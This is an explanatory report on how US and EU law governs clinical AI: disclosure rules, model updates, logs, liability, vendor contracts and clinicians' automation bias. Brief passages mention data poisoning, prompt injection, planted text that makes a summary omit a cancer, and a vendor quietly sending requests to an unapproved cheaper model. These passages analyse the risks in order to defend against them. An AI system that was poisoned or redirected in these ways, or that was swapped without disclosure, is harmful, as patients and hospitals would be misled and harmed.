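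Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, vendors must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. That wording covers adversarial examples and, most likely, prompt injection. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so the protection a hospital gets will depend on technical standards and on how strictly testing organisations apply them.

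Until August 2028, hospitals in the EU must rely on the more general security rules in the MDR and IVDR. These require manufacturers to manage information security throughout the software's life and to state what protection it needs against unauthorised access. The rules do not mention attacks on AI models.

### How the model was built and tested

The main US disclosure rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024), the part of the US health department that certifies health record software. It required makers of certified software to describe the predictive tools they supplied with it. Certification is voluntary, but certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*.

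The description consisted of 31 "source attributes", including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the uses it was unsuitable for, the data used to train and test it, and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to read this in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The deadline was 31 December 2024. Makers also had to assess and manage the tools' risks.

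ONC's rule left a large gap. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that it did not cover tools a hospital bought from another company, even if they used data from the record system and displayed their results there. ONC also dropped a proposal to make the software show when another company's source attributes were missing. The makers wrote the descriptions themselves.

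ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, repeals the requirement. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and the old duties apply until it takes effect on 28 December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the repeal covers both the source attributes and the risk management duties, including monitoring models for declining performance.

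The FDA still publishes summaries of the devices it clears, which usually include test results but much less information about training data. A federal nondiscrimination rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The repealed source attributes included whether a tool used such data, so hospitals will now have to get that information from the vendor some other way.

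Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk system will have to state in the instructions the system's tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the known circumstances that could reduce them. Where appropriate, the vendor will also have to describe how the system performs in particular groups of patients and what data was used to train and test it. The hospital receives this information, but the vendor does not have to publish it or let outsiders repeat the tests.

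### Changes to an approved model

In the US, the maker of a cleared device normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining a model. Since December 2022, however, the law has allowed FDA to approve changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

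For example, a vendor's plan for software that detects blood clots on scans might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, require testing each new version on 1,000 scans that the vendor had not used for training, and permit release only if the new version caught at least 91% of clots. An update that met these terms would not need a new submission, but extending the software to detect strokes would.

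FDA can require vendors to tell users how an update affects the safe use of the device, and the guidance recommends that vendors do so. Hospitals that get this notice can repeat their own tests, which matters because an updated device can pass the vendor's test and still perform worse on one hospital's patients.

Similarly, the AI Act will require a new assessment when a vendor makes a substantial change to a high-risk system, unless the vendor planned the change and included it in the first assessment. The vendor will also have to list the planned changes in the instructions. Under the MDR, makers of higher-risk software already need approval for changes that could affect its safety or performance.

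These rules work only if vendors report what they do. Neither the US nor the EU requires attestation or any other technical proof of which model ran, so the rules would not reveal whether a vendor used the approved model for most requests and sent the rest to a cheaper one.

### Logs

US rules on logs are broad but vague. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but doesn't list what the records must contain. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices log security events.

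Certified record software also has to produce audit reports, which show who viewed or changed a patient's record. ONC's original HTI-5 proposal would have dropped this requirement and the one for multifactor authentication, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements, but the final rule removes 14. Pennic reports that the final rule keeps the basic privacy and security requirements. An audit report that shows a nurse opened a summary does not necessarily contain the summary or the prompt used to generate it.

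The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 12 requires the logs to help identify risks and monitor the system, but does not specify what they must contain for medical AI. A vendor might record the time, software version and any errors without saving the input and output, and then nobody could use the log to find an altered result.

Vendors and hospitals will each have to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for data poisoning, which could go unnoticed for more than a year in most of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the early ones by the time anyone started to investigate.

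### A tool that sends notes to a language model

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a tool that sends a patient's notes to another company's general-purpose language model through an API and displays a summary. A more advanced version also suggests diagnoses. The vendor is independent of the hospital's record system.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's maker, summary only | HIPAA security duties; probably no device duties | Data protection law; MDR only if the tool has a medical purpose |
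| Tool's maker, diagnoses too | Device duties, unless the tool meets all four conditions for exemption | MDR now; high-risk AI duties from August 2028 |
| Model's developer | HIPAA security duties if it handles identifiable notes | Data protection law if it handles the notes; AI Act duties for general-purpose models now |
| Hospital | HIPAA; nondiscrimination rule if the tool supports care decisions | Data protection law; oversight, monitoring and logs for high-risk tools from August 2028 |

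In the US, the summary tool would largely fall outside the rules for medical software. Section 524B does not apply if the tool is not a device. HTI-1 would not have covered it either, because the record system's maker did not supply it. If planted text made the summary omit a cancer, HIPAA's duties on altered data might not apply, since the notes could have reached the model exactly as typed.

The version that suggests diagnoses could avoid device law by showing the doctor the basis for each suggestion. Otherwise, its maker would have to meet FDA's requirements for the whole product, including the parts that depend on the language model. The maker may not know how the developer trained the model or when the next update is due. Device law does not directly require the developer to disclose this, so the maker would have to negotiate for it.

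The EU regulates model developers directly. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to give companies that build products on them documentation of each model's capabilities and limits, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests and protect the models from attack. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Omnibus postponed only some duties and left the AI Act's general start date of August 2026 unchanged.

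The documentation goes to the tool's maker and, on request, to regulators. The hospital gets only what the maker passes on. If the summary tool does not count as a medical device, the maker does not have to supply the instructions that Article 13 requires, even after 2028.

### The dispute over disclosure

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC gave three reasons for repealing the source attributes: clinicians rarely opened them, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

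Most of the public comments opposed the repeal. Some argued that the descriptions were meant for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This answers ONC's first reason well, because a committee that reads a description once can protect thousands of patients whose doctors never open it. ONC's third reason is even weaker, since many decision-support tools in health records fall outside FDA's review.

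The burden on vendors is real, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the AI rules alone. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that makers of health record software have long objected to the work and the short deadlines. Their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several parts of HTI-5. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, including changes unrelated to AI, and is a total for all future years, equivalent to $108.1 million a year.

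Companies also object that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. A competitor could learn from a detailed account of which data a vendor collected and how it prepared them. This argument is strong against publishing weights or code, but the source attributes required neither. The descriptions they did require, of training data, intended uses and test results, would be much less useful for copying a model. The AI Act tries to reconcile disclosure with secrecy by requiring regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. It also protects trade secrets in the documentation that developers give to product makers, which could leave those makers without details they need.

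Disclosure can also help attackers. A public bill of materials would show which products contain a library with a known flaw. Details of a model's design can make attacks easier too. Finlayson and colleagues fooled models without using their weights, by using a stand-in with the same architecture. These risks are reasons to limit who sees technical details, but weak reasons to withhold accuracy figures or the ages of patients in a test. Section 524B limits access to the bill of materials by requiring makers to send it to FDA rather than publish it.

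A vendor's description of its product cannot replace independent testing. Epic's performance figures for its first sepsis score were well above what outside researchers found, and a source attribute would have repeated Epic's figures. The description still gives testers a specific claim to check on a stated group of patients.

Outside scrutiny can reveal problems with vendors that a government agency has not made public. In a US pilot, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. According to Nonalgorithmic, they show that the agency running the pilot sent compliance demands to four of the vendors in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency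 did not announce the demands publicly.

In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The AI may have left difficult cases for a person to decide, so this is not an error rate. But it shows how much the results depended on human review, which a description of the model would not have revealed.

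Many hospitals would struggle to do such checks alone. Health organisations have asked the US health department for help evaluating AI tools, according to the department's June 2026 summary of responses to its request for information on AI (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). The EU AI Act will let regulators demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, in limited cases, its source code, but it gives hospitals and independent researchers no such right.

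## Contracts and liability for wrong results

A contract can give a hospital rights that the regulations do not, such as notice of updates or access to the vendor's logs. Without those rights, it may be impossible to establish who caused a wrong result.

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's chest CT to an outside service in March. The service returns no alert, and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. In November, doctors find a lung tumour, and a second radiologist can see it on the March scan. The patient sues. The hospital did not record which version of the model analysed the scan, and the vendor has updated the model twice since.

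The hospital still has the scan and the report, so the patient can prove that the tumour was visible in March and that the radiologist did not report it, but cannot show what the software returned or whether it influenced the radiologist.

The hospital can send the March scan to the service again, but the result would prove little. If the current model flags the tumour, the old model may have missed it, or it may have flagged the tumour and the alert never arrived. If the current model misses the tumour, the old model probably did too, although an update could have made the model worse.

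The vendor may have a log showing that it received the scan and found nothing, but the hospital cannot check that log independently. The vendor may also have deleted the old version without doing anything wrong, because in US courts the duty to preserve evidence generally begins only when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

Complete technical records of each step would show which model ran and what it returned, but not who should pay for a wrong result. Aidoc's embolism software missed about one clot in twelve in its own test, so it can miss a clot and still be working as described.

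### Claims against the doctor, the hospital and the vendor

In a US malpractice claim, the patient must show that the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonable colleague and that this caused the harm. In the example, the radiologist is the easiest target because the evidence is on the scan. The lack of an alert is a weak defence if a reasonable radiologist would have seen the tumour without one.

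Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor could be negligent for not using it or for ignoring its output.

Jurors may already judge doctors by what AI software found. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had caught the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it and 56.3% when the radiologist had used no AI. The pattern was similar for lung cancer. Participants responded individually to a written scenario, without a trial or jury discussion, but their answers suggest that a radiologist who overrules a correct alert takes a legal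 risk and so has a reason to follow alerts even when in doubt.

A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. Since the Illinois Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, many American courts have held that a hospital also owes duties directly to patients. A patient could argue that the hospital breached these duties by choosing the AI service carelessly or never testing it. This argument grows stronger as testing becomes normal, and most US hospitals with predictive AI already evaluate at least some of their models after installation.

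A product liability claim against the vendor focuses on the product instead of anyone's conduct. The patient usually has to show that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and faces several obstacles:

- Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product and let a claim proceed, but that was an early ruling in a case unrelated to medical care.
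- The maker of a medical product can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then supposed to pass on what matters to the patient.
- In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market through the lighter clearance process, which generally leaves such claims open.
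- The patient may need an expert to show that a safer design was feasible, which is hard to do without the model's weights or training data. A lawsuit lets the patient's lawyers demand documents from the vendor, but the expert analysis is expensive.

Few published court decisions deal with medical AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country now hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama case shows that a health care vendor can still avoid liability by leaving the final decision to a doctor.

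### How a contract moves the loss

A vendor's contract can also determine how much the hospital gets back after compensating a patient, mainly through two kinds of clause. A limitation of liability caps what the vendor owes, and an indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses.

If a patient wins $2 million from a hospital for harm caused entirely by a vendor's model, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $150,000, the hospital recovers $150,000 and bears the other $1.85 million. If the hospital has also agreed to indemnify the vendor, and the patient sues the vendor instead, the hospital may have to pay both the damages and the vendor's legal costs.

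These clauses do not normally bind the patient, who never signed the contract. But they affect safety because a vendor that bears little of the loss has less reason to prevent it. The hospital bears most of the loss but cannot inspect or repair the model.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American coalition of health care organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector, lists one-sided contract terms among the main risks of outside AI. It also reports that some vendors refuse to sign the agreement that HIPAA requires before a contractor can handle identifiable patient data.

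### What the Council tells hospitals to ask for

The Council's April 2026 guide covers an AI product from the decision to buy it until the hospital stops using it. Before signing, the hospital should ask for a list of the product's models, outside services and other components, and ask how the vendor checks its own suppliers. It should also ask about earlier model failures and recalls, and about protection against data poisoning and prompt injection.

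The guide recommends putting the same questions to existing vendors. AI often arrives in an update to a medical device or record system the hospital already owns, without anyone assessing the new risk.

The table summarises the guide's main contract terms. The guide offers most of the time limits as examples.

| Subject | Suggested terms |
|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, or 72 hours for security patches; release notes and test results; a test copy; the right to delay or reject an update; help with returning to the old version |
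| Suppliers | A list of outside models, services and data sources; notice of changes; the right to reject a subcontractor |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 to 48 hours; help with the investigation; a report on the cause |
| Audits | Access to check security, data flows, AI governance and validation records |
| Exit | 12 to 18 months' notice before the vendor ends a product; data returned within 30 days in a format other systems can read; help with moving to a replacement |

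The update terms would have helped most in the example of the missed tumour. Dated update notices would have let the hospital work out which version was running in March, even though it had not stored the version with the result. A vendor that promises to restore an old version also has to keep it, at least for a while, so the hospital might have been able to run the March scan on that version again.

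A vendor that runs one model for all its customers may find it hard to let each hospital reject updates, because it would have to keep several versions running and secure. A more realistic contract term might require the vendor to keep each retired version for a fixed number of years and rerun disputed cases on it. The hospital would still have to trust that the vendor used the right version, unless the vendor supplied technical proof.

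The guide also recommends that limits on liability and indemnities be mutual, and that the contract allocate liability for harm caused by AI errors. Mutual terms can still affect the two sides unequally. If each side's liability is capped at $150,000 and a patient wins a $2 million judgment against the hospital, the hospital bears most of it. A hospital would do better with a higher cap, or none, for injuries caused by a fault in the model.

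The Health Sector Coordinating Council states that use of the guide is not required, does not guarantee compliance with the law and is no substitute for a lawyer. The terms become binding only if a vendor agrees to them, and a rural hospital has much less bargaining power than a large hospital group. However, staff from the device makers Philips, BD and Boston Scientific contributed to the guide alongside hospital staff, which makes it harder for a vendor to dismiss the terms as unreasonable. A patient's lawyer could also cite the guide as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

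### How the American Medical Association divides responsibility

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published its liability framework on 29 October 2026, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*. The issue brief gives doctors, AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA thinks it unfair to make doctors the last barrier against harm, because they have little say in how companies build AI tools or how hospitals install them. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

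Two weeks later, the AMA adopted a more specific policy. It called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also said that hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible if they require staff to use a product and it causes a harmful error, and that AI companies should have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The insurance requirement would matter most with small vendors, which might otherwise go bankrupt before paying a large judgment.

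The argument about control is strong for many failures in hospital AI. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the physician may have no way to check the inputs. The same applies to a substituted model or an altered result. The argument is weaker for the missed tumour, because the radiologist had the original scan.

The phrase "as intended" could also leave the physicians with little protection. Vendors write the statement of intended use, which often requires a physician to review the result independently. A physician who accepted a wrong result without that review would not have used the product as intended, so the vendor could shift liability back to the physician.

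Neither the brief nor the policy has legal force. Legislatures would have to enact the changes, and the AMA represents one of the parties that would benefit. In a statement on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA supported limiting physicians' liability for AI errors. Hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a black box, so they want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk.

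Fully shielding physicians from liability would also weaken their incentive to check results. If neither the doctor nor the hospital could lose a lawsuit over a result they failed to check, the patient would depend entirely on how careful the vendor was. Holding each party responsible for what it could have prevented avoids this problem, but it only works if someone can prove what went wrong.

### The European Union's new rules on evidence

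The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes that proof easier for patients. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether it covered software.

The new directive expressly covers software, including cloud software. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a patient might have a claim against the developer of a model inside another company's product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when they assess this.

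A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product was sold. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software updates, or by the lack of a security update, while the software remains under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer's liability to the patient is also not reduced when someone else contributes to the harm. If an intruder used a security flaw in the product to change a result, the manufacturer could not reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the intruder.

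A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

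In the example, a European patient could obtain the vendor's logs and test results without first proving how the model failed. But the order covers only evidence the vendor still has. It is unclear whether a vendor that deleted the old model in good faith would face the presumption, so the hospital would still benefit from a contract requiring the vendor to keep the model. One missed tumour would also not be enough to prove the patient's case, because nobody is entitled to expect software that never misses.

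The vendor cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the patient. It can use one to limit what it owes the hospital, because only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. National law determines whether the hospital or doctor was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

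### Whether clinicians can catch the errors

Many organisations handle responsibility for wrong results by keeping a clinician in charge. A speaker on an AMA panel, quoted in Medical Economics, said physicians are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do. In Goh and colleagues' security plan, the final and most critical layer is approval by a clinician or administrator for actions such as changing a patient's record.

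Human approval works well against an obviously wrong action, such as ordering a drug for the wrong patient, but less well when the AI gives plausible advice. People tend to rely on such advice too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received advice without errors, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

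Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. The physicians with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases it concerned, it lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

The trial was small, and the physicians worked from written cases rather than with patients. Part of the gap also arises because the trial compared bad advice with good advice instead of with no advice. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on training to prevent such errors, because these physicians did worse even though they had more AI training than most doctors and were free not to consult the AI.

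Experienced radiologists also make mistakes when an AI suggestion is wrong, though fewer than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of every level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced in 46%. Because no real AI produced the suggestions, the study's age matters less than it would in a test of a particular model.

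Both studies showed participants far more errors than a good clinical product would make. This could have made them more suspicious than doctors in daily practice, who see a long series of correct results before a wrong one. Overreliance might therefore be worse in a real clinic, although clinicians there also have other information and can examine the patient.

These findings make it hard to defend a rule that holds clinicians responsible for every error. The standard in malpractice law is what a reasonable colleague would have done. If most radiologists follow a wrong suggestion under the same conditions, following it may meet that standard. But a jury already knows where the tumour is, which makes the mistake look easier to avoid than it was.

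A clinician can fairly be held to duties people can perform, such as opening the scan instead of accepting the report. The organisation that designs the work should answer for errors that careful people reliably miss, because it can change the conditions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide does not fully reflect this division of responsibility, because it classes decision support as medium impact if clinicians make the final decision, on the assumption that checks will catch the errors. A hospital should test that assumption before it uses the lower rating, for example by adding known errors to a simulated worklist and counting how many its staff catch.

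### Reading the case before seeing the AI's answer

A common reply is that doctors can preserve their judgment by reaching a conclusion before they see the AI's result. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often.

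They agreed with the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the method made them more independent but not better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, perhaps because committing to an answer makes people defend it.

Doctors who first read a case themselves can still abandon a correct answer when the AI gives wrong advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct assessment after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it appeared to make these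 errors larger.

Accuracy may fall only slightly when physicians give their own opinion before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 70 US physicians who diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. The trial shows that giving an opinion first preserves most of the benefit of good advice, but it did not test whether this protects against bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice.

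The evidence therefore supports having radiologists read scans before they see the AI's result as a partial safeguard, since they have to look at the images anyway. If the hospital saves this first reading with a time stamp, an investigator in a dispute can also tell whether the radiologist missed a tumour independently or found it and then dropped it because the AI did not flag it.

Reading the source before the AI's output cannot help when somebody has already altered the scan, and it is impractical for services meant to save people that reading. A nurse who had to read the whole chart first would no longer need the AI's summary, and no specialist can review millions of genetic variants before the software filters them. A hospital that introduces such a service to save this work cannot reasonably expect the nurse or specialist to catch what the service leaves out. The hospital has to arrange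 another check, such as comparing a random sample of summaries with the full charts, and negotiate with the vendor over who pays for the errors that remain.
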